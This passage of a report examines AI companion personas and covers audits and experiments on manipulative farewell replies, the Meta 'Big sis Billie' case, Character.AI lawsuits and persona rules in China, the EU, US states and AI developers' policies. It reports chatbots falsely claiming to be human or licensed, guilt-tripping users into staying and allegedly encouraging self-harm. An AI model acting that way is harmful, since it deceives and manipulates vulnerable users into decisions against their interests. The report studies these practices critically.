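Participants in both trials had a fixed daily task, whereas users of companion apps can leave whenever they like, and many apps earn more if they stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer.

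| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. The paper's abstract calls the messages "real farewells", but a language model wrote them. In logs of actual users from Cleverbot, Flourish and an earlier laboratory study, only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye. If users of the five apps behave similarly, between 4% (0.115 × 0.374) and 9% (0.232 × 0.374) of their conversations would include such a manipulative reply.

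Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that an app can offer a companion without these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the contrast to the apps' aims and incentives. That is plausible, but an audit of replies can't establish that the other companies intended the tactics. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI offer a huge range of characters, many of them made by users, and a possessive reply may reflect how the character was written.

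An experiment then tested whether such replies work. For 15 minutes, 1,161 Americans chatted with a companion called Jessie, which they knew was an AI. They then had to say goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
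| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that they are leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one. The abstract reports an increase of "up to 14×", which must refer to messages, because time rose only about sixfold. The multiple is large partly because people who got the polite reply sent almost no messages. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to conversations with Jessie.

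The reply that hinted at a secret hardly needs a persona, because it worked through curiosity, which an anonymous program could arouse just as well. Begging, which makes sense only from a character who seems to have feelings, had the smallest effect. In the statistical analysis, neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Some people wrote back because they were angry.

The researchers also read the replies of 250 people to a manipulative goodbye. About 43% were polite, and 75% said again that they were leaving. Even among those whose arm Jessie had "grabbed", 44% answered politely. This fits the idea that social presence makes it awkward for people to refuse a request, even from something they know is a machine. But everyone talked to Jessie, so the experiment doesn't show that her name or character caused the politeness. Researchers could test this by having a nameless, mechanical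 chatbot send the same replies.

In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app for good and to criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

### What a survey of voice-assistant users leaves open

Surveys reach people who use an assistant at home, but the researchers don't control what those people use. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, an October 2026 news article from the University of Kansas, describes how Andrew Chen's team surveyed 277 voice assistant users. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less of a security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was linked to lower perceived risk only through enjoyment.

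The data allow explanations other than the cause and effect presented in the article's title. People who enjoy their assistant for practical reasons, such as its reliable alarms, may come to see it as both friendlier and safer. The whole pattern could also arise if some respondents tend to give favourable ratings. Chen's team used structural equation modelling, which assumes the direction of each link, as did the statistical model in the experiment with David.

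The survey covered only people who still used an assistant. If anything, this should have made the link between enjoyment and lower perceived risk harder to detect. Worried people tend to keep using an assistant only if they enjoy it a lot, so high enjoyment should accompany high worry more often among remaining users than among people in general.

In Reani and colleagues' experiment, perceived human-likeness was also linked only indirectly to lower perceived risk, but the risk there came from investment advice, not poor security. Neither study recorded whether people took more risks. The word "disregard" also implies that the danger was real and that users underestimated it, which ratings of perceived risk can't show.

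### Health secrets in interviews and chat logs

A persona would matter more for privacy if it led users to believe in protections that don't exist. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for mental health support. Seven assumed that health privacy laws such as HIPAA protected their conversations. HIPAA binds US doctors and insurers but not most chatbot companies. The researchers conclude that people mistook humanlike empathy for humanlike accountability.

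The quoted reasons only partly support this. One woman compared ChatGPT to a therapist, recalling the confidentiality papers she had signed in therapy and assuming the chatbot's terms of use contained something similar. A man thought health information should have the same protection whoever receives it. Neither mentioned the chatbot's warmth. A persona may have encouraged these beliefs, or people may have expected the usual privacy rules to apply.

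Participants also had strong reasons to confide that had little to do with persona. About half found professional help too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it wasn't a person who could judge her, which fits the machine heuristic. Ten took precautions such as leaving out names or presenting their problems as a story about somebody else. Eleven took none, some because they trusted the company and others because they thought precautions were pointless.

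*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model classified about 21% of them as containing personal health information. Much of this was mild, such as a user's age in a question about exercise, but 3.6% of conversations carried a high or extreme privacy risk. ChatGPT also saved facts from conversations to its long-term memory, and users had explicitly asked for this in fewer than 5% of cases.

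Zaman and Hoque argue that the chatbot's polite, empathetic manner leads people to treat it as a confidant. Their data can't test this because they didn't compare it with a colder assistant. The differences between groups suggest that other causes matter a great deal. Health information appeared in 33% of conversations in Brazil and in 18% to 19% in each of the other three countries, and it was more common among women than men. If ChatGPT has much the same default persona everywhere, persona alone can't explain these gaps. Access to doctors, customs about discussing illness and who donated their logs are possible explanations.

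### "Big sis Billie"

Individual cases are the weakest evidence about causes, but they can reveal dangers that no ethical experiment would create. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, packed a bag to visit a woman in New York who was actually a Meta chatbot he had met on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot combined many cues. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case from the family's account and the chat transcript in the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

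| Cue | What the user saw |
|---|---|
| Name and role | "Big sis Billie", an older sister and confidante |
| Picture | A stylised image of a dark-haired woman |
| Conversational style | Flirting, heart emojis and talk of blushing |
| Setting | The same inbox as messages from family and friends |
| Sign of authenticity | A blue check mark beside the picture |
| Claims about itself | That it was real, had feelings for the user and lived at a particular address |

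The conversation opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the chatbot's name. When Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot insisted that it was. He then asked where Billie lived, and it gave him a street address and a door code.

Wongbandue set off that evening although his wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of it. Police told his wife they couldn't stop him, but they persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He fell near a car park while hurrying to the train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

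The persona was not solely to blame for this. Wongbandue had a stroke years earlier, and he had recently become confused and got lost in his own neighbourhood. His family was waiting for a dementia screening. The fall could have happened on any hurried trip in the dark. The picture, the check mark and the flirting also came together, so nobody can say whether he would have gone if one of them had been missing.

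The chatbot's false claim to be real is the easiest factor to connect to his decision, because he asked several times whether it was real before accepting the invitation. The claim also contradicted the chatbot's own label. His daughter thinks the truth would probably have deterred him. Her judgement is about one man, but it fits the labelling experiments, in which labels had the most effect when they corrected a belief that mattered to the decision.

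Meta declined to comment on the death. After questions from Reuters, it removed passages from its internal guidelines that had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The guidelines did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people, and Meta did not change its rules on romantic role play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates, and a Reuters reporter found that Meta's chatbots still assured users they were real.

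### Character.AI and the question "Are you human?"

Some chatbots from companies other than Meta also deny being AI. In *The Ticker Tape*, the law scholar Andelka Phillips reports that in November 2026 she asked companions on several platforms whether they were human. On Character.AI, where users talk to characters that they or other people have created, one answered "Yes, I am" and mentioned travelling through time. A character playing Oscar Wilde also insisted that it was human. On the app Nastia, one companion said it was not quite human and another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Pi replied that it was an AI.

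The Character.AI characters had names or backstories, and the time traveller also came with descriptions of a tilted head and a soft laugh. But Phillips knew they were programs and was testing them, so their answers did not change what she did. The answers also don't show how common such claims are, because she published only a handful.

These claims also differ in how deceptive they are. Someone who chats with an Oscar Wilde persona in 2026 is unlikely to believe that Wilde is alive, and may want the chatbot to stay in character. Nastia's "flesh and blood" companion is harder to excuse because its answer gave no hint of a fictional role. The same words can be part of a game or a lie, depending on whether the user asked sincerely. Wongbandue did ask sincerely, and he also told the chatbot about his stroke and confusion.

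Children may find it harder than adults to tell an AI character from a real person. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a campaign group, tested Character.AI with accounts registered to fictional children. Some characters claimed to be real humans, invented evidence and cast doubt on adults who disagreed. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, also warns that characters may claim to be real despite the platform's disclaimers. Because the testers were adults, these tests show what a child could encounter but not what a child would believe or do.

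Personas that claim a profession are another concern, because the claim gives users a reason to follow their advice. Michigan Public (2026) reported in May that Pennsylvania was suing Character.AI over characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals. *No License Required* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) describes conversations with five of the platform's most popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters. It found weak safeguards, poor privacy protection and a tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear. A false claim to a medical licence differs from a human name because patients have good reason to rely on a real licence.

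The most serious accusations concern harm to children. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its characters. She argued that these conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his death, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Kentucky sued in January 2026. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the state's unredacted complaint alleges that characters encouraged users to starve and injure themselves.

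In these cases, too, the persona was only one of several possible causes. The content of the alleged messages was harmful regardless of the name or face attached to it. A character who seems to care may give such messages more force, but a lawsuit about one conversation doesn't compare it with a plain chatbot saying the same things. The users were also young, and some spent months on the platform. Character.AI has over 20 million monthly users, according to the Kentucky Attorney General (2026). In a group that large, some people will have a crisis whatever app they use, so the number of reported cases can't show how much the characters added to the risk.

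Character.AI has changed its product since the first lawsuits. In October 2025, it announced that it would stop under-18s from talking to its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour alleged by Kentucky in October 2026, but a brief test by one adult does not prove that it has stopped. Earlier in 2026, the company settled several lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide, so no court ruled on the cause in those cases.

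Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, which will continue to operate. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts and that a court hearing on it is still due in December.

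The attorneys general of 42 states have moved to block a bankrupt chatbot startup from selling its data, which they say includes the chat histories of 2.1 million accounts belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

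## What laws and company policies say about personas

Existing rules mostly deal with false claims, dependence and children, and seldom restrict names, faces or voices. In the case of "David", the financial chatbot, a government could forbid the developer to give it a human name. It could also allow the name but bar the chatbot from claiming to be human or to hold an adviser's licence, ban effects such as making users dependent, whatever the chatbot is called, or keep children from using it.

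### China's law on human-like services

China has gone furthest in regulating AI personas. On 10 April 2026, its internet regulator and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 2 covers services that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless they involve such interaction.

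David would therefore fall outside the law as long as he only recommended funds. If he also checked on the user every evening and comforted them after a divorce, the law would probably apply, even with the same name and photograph.

Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* calls the idea of sustained emotional interaction "murky" and notes that providers have to judge much of it for themselves. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the law was still a draft. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system detects the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style". Under this test, a human name, face or voice would make no difference, and a system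 could qualify without any warmth, for example by detecting anger and shortening its replies.

Article 10 forbids providers from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 8 bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their legitimate interests. It also bans pandering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships.

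Translators disagree about one word in that last ban. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins dependence and damaged relationships with "and", while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". Dependence alone would be enough under "or", but under "and" a regulator would also have to show that a user's friendships or family life had suffered.

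Article 8 also prohibits content that coaxes or tricks users into revealing private information. This would clearly cover the empathic chatbot that Zhan and colleagues built to harvest personal data. It is less clear how the rule applies to ordinary companion chatbots, which can hardly comfort users without asking what is wrong.

Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI (Article 18). When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must repeat that the content comes from an AI, using a pop-up or something equally noticeable. After every two hours of continuous use, they must advise the user to watch the time. Most people in the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues would probably never have seen this advice, since they averaged about four to six minutes a day. It will reach only people who don't take breaks, mainly very heavy users.

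Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword. The service may not continue the conversation to hold the user back. This rule covers all five manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested with the companion Jessie. A provider breaks it by delaying the user, even if the delay does no harm.

The strictest rule on personas, in Article 14, bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for all minors. Other human-like services need a parent's or guardian's consent if the user is under 14. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which guardians can block particular characters and limit spending.

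A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when it launches a human-like service, and again in certain cases, such as when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the assessment has been submitted. Just Security notes that the assessment doesn't measure emotional dependence separately, so regulators may have to infer it from figures such as hours of use. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, so the power to shut down a service is a much greater threat to a large company.

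### How the Chinese law changed

The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft for comment, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, in December 2025. The table compares it with the final law.

| Subject | Draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction with a human-like service | Continuing emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other services under 14 |
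| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or other particular people in their lives | Guidance and risk warnings, with no specific ban on imitation |
| Manipulation | Banned if it leads to unreasonable decisions | Banned if it leads to unreasonable decisions and harms the user's legitimate interests |
| Coaxing out information | Ban covers secret or sensitive information | Ban also covers private and personal information |
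| Pop-up about AI content | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence | On signs of dependence |
| Two-hour reminder | Advises the user to pause | Advises the user to watch the time |
| Explicit suicide threats | A human takes over the conversation | The provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent needed for all conversation data | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
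| Fines | None specified in the draft itself | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The final law is stricter than the draft on virtual relatives for minors and less strict for older people. The draft would have let a 15-year-old have an AI girlfriend with a guardian's permission, which the final law bans. The draft would also have barred an elderly widow from having an AI imitation of her husband, but the final law has no specific rule against this. Article 6 encourages companionship services for older people, although the general bans on manipulation and induced dependence still apply to those services.

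Some changes made the law easier to comply with. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that regulators would soften the consent rule for training data, because almost all AI companies use conversations to improve their models. They also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that human takeovers could make a crisis worse, because a stranger suddenly joins a conversation the user thought was private.

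A second Chinese proposal covers appearance and voice more directly. CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) says the proposal defines a digital virtual human as a virtual image that simulates human appearance and has characteristics such as a voice, behaviour or personality. The proposal would protect real people against copies that violate their rights to their name, image or reputation. Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026) reports that it would also require prominent "digital human" labels and ban virtual intimate relationships for children. The public consultation closed on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. Under the proposal, a company could invent a human face for its assistant if it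 labelled the face and didn't copy a real person's without permission.

### Companies that removed whole personas

The Interim Measures don't forbid adults from having or designing an AI partner. But Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down user-built characters around the July deadline. They had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, respectively, in March 2026, according to Just Security. Tencent's Yuanbao had shut down its user-built characters on 30 June. All three kept their general assistants.

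Some users had ten days' notice before losing characters they had talked to every day for two years or had modelled on a dead relative. Some parents were relieved. The companies removed far more personas than the law on dependence required, possibly because removing every custom character was easier than working out which ones involved sustained emotional interaction.

The restriction was also uneven, because smaller apps kept running. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to its companion app, Maoxiang. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July, the app "may" require age verification, and it is largely up to users or guardians to turn on the mode for minors. That mode protects children by offering only four characters: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper. A child who registers with an adult's details can avoid this limit.

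### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has no special category for companions, but two of its articles affect personas. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025 (*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur), bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy). The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

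The harm threshold excludes a lot of manipulation. Jessie's most effective reply kept people in the conversation for only 82 seconds longer than a polite goodbye did. A regulator could call that manipulative, but would struggle to show that 82 seconds is likely to cause significant harm. A case based on months of lost sleep would be stronger, though the regulator would need evidence that the replies caused it. Under China's rule on goodbyes, a regulator would not have to show harm.

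David's name would not breach Article 5, because users can see it and it misleads nobody who knows he is a program. His invented story about putting his mother's savings into the fund is deceptive, and could break the law if it was likely to make users lose their savings. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, the European Commission's guidance says that a chatbot uses a deceptive technique if it poses as a user's friend or relative with a synthetic voice. Developers can make a voice sound as human as they like, provided that it doesn't deceive people about whose voice it is.

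### The European Union's duty to identify an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design their systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. An amending law, which entered into force on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, delayed some other duties. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the delay doesn't cover systems that interact directly with people.

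The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how companies can meet these obligations under the AI Act. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably rely on them. Under the guidelines, it isn't enough to call a chatbot an "assistant", which could also mean a person, or to mention AI only in the terms and conditions. A voice system needs a spoken statement at the start, because a distinctive tone isn't enough.

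Companies can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly, requiring that there be "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. Human cues make the exception harder to use, and the factors the Commission lists include a genuinely human-sounding voice, a profile picture of a human, writing style and advanced personalisation. The Commission also rejects the argument that the exception applies because everyone now knows about chatbots, since people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

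These cues therefore add a small legal burden in the EU. A company can give its chatbot a photograph of a person, but it then has to add a notice that it might otherwise have been able to omit.

One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier situations, such as financial and health advice, conversations with children or elderly people, and companions that users may become attached to. A system must also identify itself as an AI whenever someone asks whether it is one, or when the conversation suggests that they are confused about this. "Big sis Billie", the Meta chatbot that told Thongbue Wongbandue it was real, would have failed both requirements.

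AI agents that act for someone else must also disclose whom they represent. If an agent called David phones a bank on a customer's behalf, it must say that it is an AI and that it is calling for that customer.

Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, and those that break Article 5 up to €35 million or 7%. For most companies, the limit is whichever is higher, the fixed sum or the percentage. These sums are far above China's maximum. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC that included tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, argues that EU law still has gaps. It focuses on features such as memory, constant availability and mirroring users' emotions, which can build a relationship even when everyone knows that the companion is an AI.

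### State laws in the United States

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Its definition mentions "anthropomorphic features", which help bring a product under the law, but the law doesn't prohibit them. It excludes customer service bots, as well as simple voice assistants that don't maintain a relationship.

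The operator must reveal that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It also needs a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break, and it must have safeguards against showing them sexually explicit material. Singer and Sheehan compare this reminder with China's two-hour reminder, which applies to adults too.

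Enforcement also differs. Californians harmed by a violation can sue the operator for damages, while the Chinese regulator can intervene before a product launches. Courts can consider an individual case in detail, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 489, has barred developers and operators from using terms, letters or phrases that imply that a licensed human health professional is providing an AI's advice. The ban covers how the system behaves as well as how it is advertised. It restricts names only when they suggest a qualification, so an assistant that gives medical advice could break the law if it is called "Dr David", but not if it is called "David" and says it is an AI.

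New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It defines them as systems that remember earlier conversations, ask about emotions without being prompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must be able to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users of any age that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

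AI companion laws in Oregon and Washington will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Just Security, they ban certain manipulative tactics, including messages that simulate abandonment, but only when the user is a minor. For example, a companion that begs a 17-year-old not to leave could break these laws.

### Federal proposals and inquiries

States were still the main regulators of companion chatbots in the summer of 2026, when Just Security called for federal rules on emotional dependence. The most relevant federal bill is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced with bipartisan support in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to state regularly that they are not human and do not provide licensed professional services. These statements would restrict what a persona can claim, but a chatbot could still have a human name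 and a loving manner.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of their AI companions. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

An older FTC post, *Succor Borne Every Minute*, warned companies not to exploit people's attachment to avatars and bots, for example by getting them to pay for more services or steering them to affiliated businesses. The warning would apply to a companion that recommends its owner's products, even if the user knows it is an AI. But the post was guidance and created no new legal duty.

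### What AI developers allow

Companies that develop language models also set rules for businesses that build products on them. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document that describes how its model Claude should behave, allows a business to give Claude a different name and personality, but not to make it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Role play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying, so Claude can stay in character as Oscar Wilde if a user asks it to. The European Commission's guidance is stricter as written, because it calls for a system to identify itself whenever someone asks about its nature.

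The September 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy also requires businesses to tell consumers that they are talking to an AI. In areas such as healthcare, law and finance, businesses must have a qualified professional review advice before it reaches consumers. The constitution treats affection mainly in terms of its effects. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it or use it more than is good for them.

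OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also lets businesses choose a persona. The 2025 versions allow the persona to present itself as a different AI model, but rule out lies that amount to deception or manipulation against the user's interests. This leaves more to judgement than Anthropic's rule. A chatbot's false claim to be human would presumably break OpenAI's rule if the user was about to travel to meet it, but this is less clear if the user only wants to know who is answering questions about a parcel.

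OpenAI added a section in October 2025 that discourages model behaviour likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on it. OpenAI has stricter rules for teenagers. According to Just Security, ChatGPT may move users it identifies as probably under 18 to a version with safeguards against sexual or romantic role play.

The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans impersonating a real person without disclosing it, in order to deceive. It also bans deceptive claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health, finance and law. Under this policy, a business could call its assistant "David" but could not pass it off as a real adviser named David.

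According to Horwitz, Meta's internal guidelines allowed chatbots to claim to be real people and to engage in romantic role play with adults.

Character.AI bars under-18s from talking to its characters. It also shows an extra warning when a character's name includes a word such as "doctor" or "therapist", telling users not to rely on the character for professional advice. Like California's law on health licences, this rule applies to a name only when it claims a profession. Even with the warnings, some characters falsely told Phillips that they were human. The pending sale of the app could lead to new rules.

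### Names, voices and gender

None of these laws or policies bans an AI from having an ordinary human name, a human-sounding voice or a gender. A name becomes a problem if the AI uses it to impersonate a real person or, in California, if it implies that the AI has a health licence. Voices and pictures can trigger a duty to add a label, or serve as evidence of deception. The laws and policies don't restrict gender, so a company can choose a female voice because it expects customers to treat it as more cooperative.

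China's ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors comes closest to restricting a persona itself. It applies even if the child knows the character is an AI and comes to no harm. But it restricts the character's relationship with the child, so a homework helper can have the same name, face and voice as a banned virtual partner.

| Rule | Persona cue or behaviour it reaches | What it does about it |
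|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | Role as a partner or relative | Bans it for minors |
| China, Interim Measures | Pandering, manipulation and delayed goodbyes | Bans them for users of all ages, with conditions on the first two |
| China, draft on digital humans | Human appearance; copies of real people | Would require a label and protect the person copied |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative or deceptive behaviour, such as posing as a relative with a synthetic voice | Bans it if it distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely |
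| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Human-sounding voice, human picture, humanlike writing | Makes it harder to avoid an AI label |
| California, SB 243 | Companion that people could mistake for a human | Requires an AI label |
| California, AB 489 | Title or phrase that implies a health licence | Bans it |
| New York, companion law | Companion that remembers users and asks about their emotions | Requires an AI label and reminders |
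| Anthropic, constitution | Denial of being an AI | Bans it if the user sincerely asks |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Deceptive persona; encouragement of emotional reliance | Bans deception against the user's interests; discourages reliance |
| Google, prohibited uses policy | Impersonation of a real person; false expertise | Bans them if the purpose is to deceive |
| Character.AI, product rules | Professional title in a character's name | Adds a warning |

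## Arguments for and against restricting persona features

Current rules mostly let the company that offers an assistant choose its name, voice and manner. Whether governments should restrict these choices more depends partly on how much personas affect people and partly on which kinds of influence are wrong in themselves.

Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, argue that recent language models often write more persuasively and empathetically than people do, although the models have no real empathy. MindBlog's *Benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025) quotes their central question of whether developers should embrace these abilities or "dehumanize" the systems.

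*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from Google DeepMind, distinguishes between harms that result from persuasion and harms in the process itself, which helps to sort the arguments. If the financial chatbot David honestly explains why a fund looks good and the fund then collapses, the user suffers an outcome harm. If David falsely claims to have put his mother's savings into the fund and it does well, the user gains money but suffers a process harm, because David bypassed their judgement.

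### False beliefs and autonomy

The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues that human-like AI can harm people's autonomy even if nobody means to deceive them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, set out her argument in three steps:

1. Talking to a conversational AI is likely to make users falsely believe that it has some human attributes.
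2. Such false beliefs undermine users' autonomy.
3. Talking to a conversational AI is therefore likely to undermine users' autonomy.

*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) explains that Marchegiani bases her objection on false beliefs rather than deception because deception may require an intention to mislead. On her account, a developer can't answer the objection by saying that they only wanted the assistant to sound pleasant.

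The first premise has some support. The Uehiro Oxford Institute cites a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT has neither a human name nor a face by default, so restricting those cues would probably leave much of this belief in place. A relationship-seeking style can also strengthen the belief, as it did in a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

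The second premise needs a limit, because everyone holds some false beliefs and most are harmless. Marchegiani's *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (2024), an earlier essay, offers two tests. Under the intention test, a false belief undermines autonomy if it stops a person's choice from matching their intention, as when someone who wants to go to Oxford boards a train to Cambridge. If they board the Oxford train but wrongly think it continues to Manchester, their choice still matches their intention. Under the materiality test, which comes from the law on medical consent, a false belief matters if a reasonable person in the same position would take the truth into account.

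These tests distinguish persona cues that the general argument treats alike. A user who vaguely imagines that David has a personality, but picks a fund for its low fees, is like the passenger who is wrong about Manchester. A user who picks the fund because David claims to have risked his family's money fails both tests, as does someone who follows medical advice because the assistant claims to be a nurse. The argument is therefore strong against false claims that affect a decision, but much weaker against names and pictures.

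Marchegiani also argues that people who mistake an AI for a human apply the wrong social norms to it, for example by being patient with a help-desk program to avoid hurting its feelings. She cites the sales calls in which telling customers they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. But those customers also thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable when they were told, which would have reduced sales regardless of social norms. The later experiment with truck drivers also found a much smaller loss.

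Personas may not encourage the beliefs that most affect whether people take an assistant's advice. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning accepted more of its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings accepted slightly less. This is a correlation, but it suggests that overestimating an assistant's competence endangers decisions more than overestimating its inner life does.

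### Automatic responses and informed choice

If people respond socially to a machine even when they know what it is, telling them it's a machine won't remove the response. Consent and AI labels rely on informing people, so on this argument they can't make a persuasive persona acceptable.

Filler words made truck drivers more responsive even when the chatbot had said it was a chatbot. Freire and colleagues also cite a study of students who spent a week learning to program Alexa. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, but did not see it as significantly less human. Understanding how an assistant works may do little to reduce its social appeal.

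But the claim that people cannot switch off these responses is too strong. Heyselaar's replication did not find the classic politeness effect, and people are much less generous to machines than to humans. Gabriel and colleagues also suggest safeguards besides knowledge, such as a short delay before the assistant shows its advice, to make users think for themselves. A delay could help even if the user still finds the assistant charming.

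Opponents of restrictions argue that adults may choose to be moved by something they know is unreal. People cry at films without being deceived, and a person who sets up an AI companion may be doing something similar. Ferrario and colleagues found some support for this view among ethicists, who consider an illusion less troubling if people knowingly take part in it, for example as entertainment.

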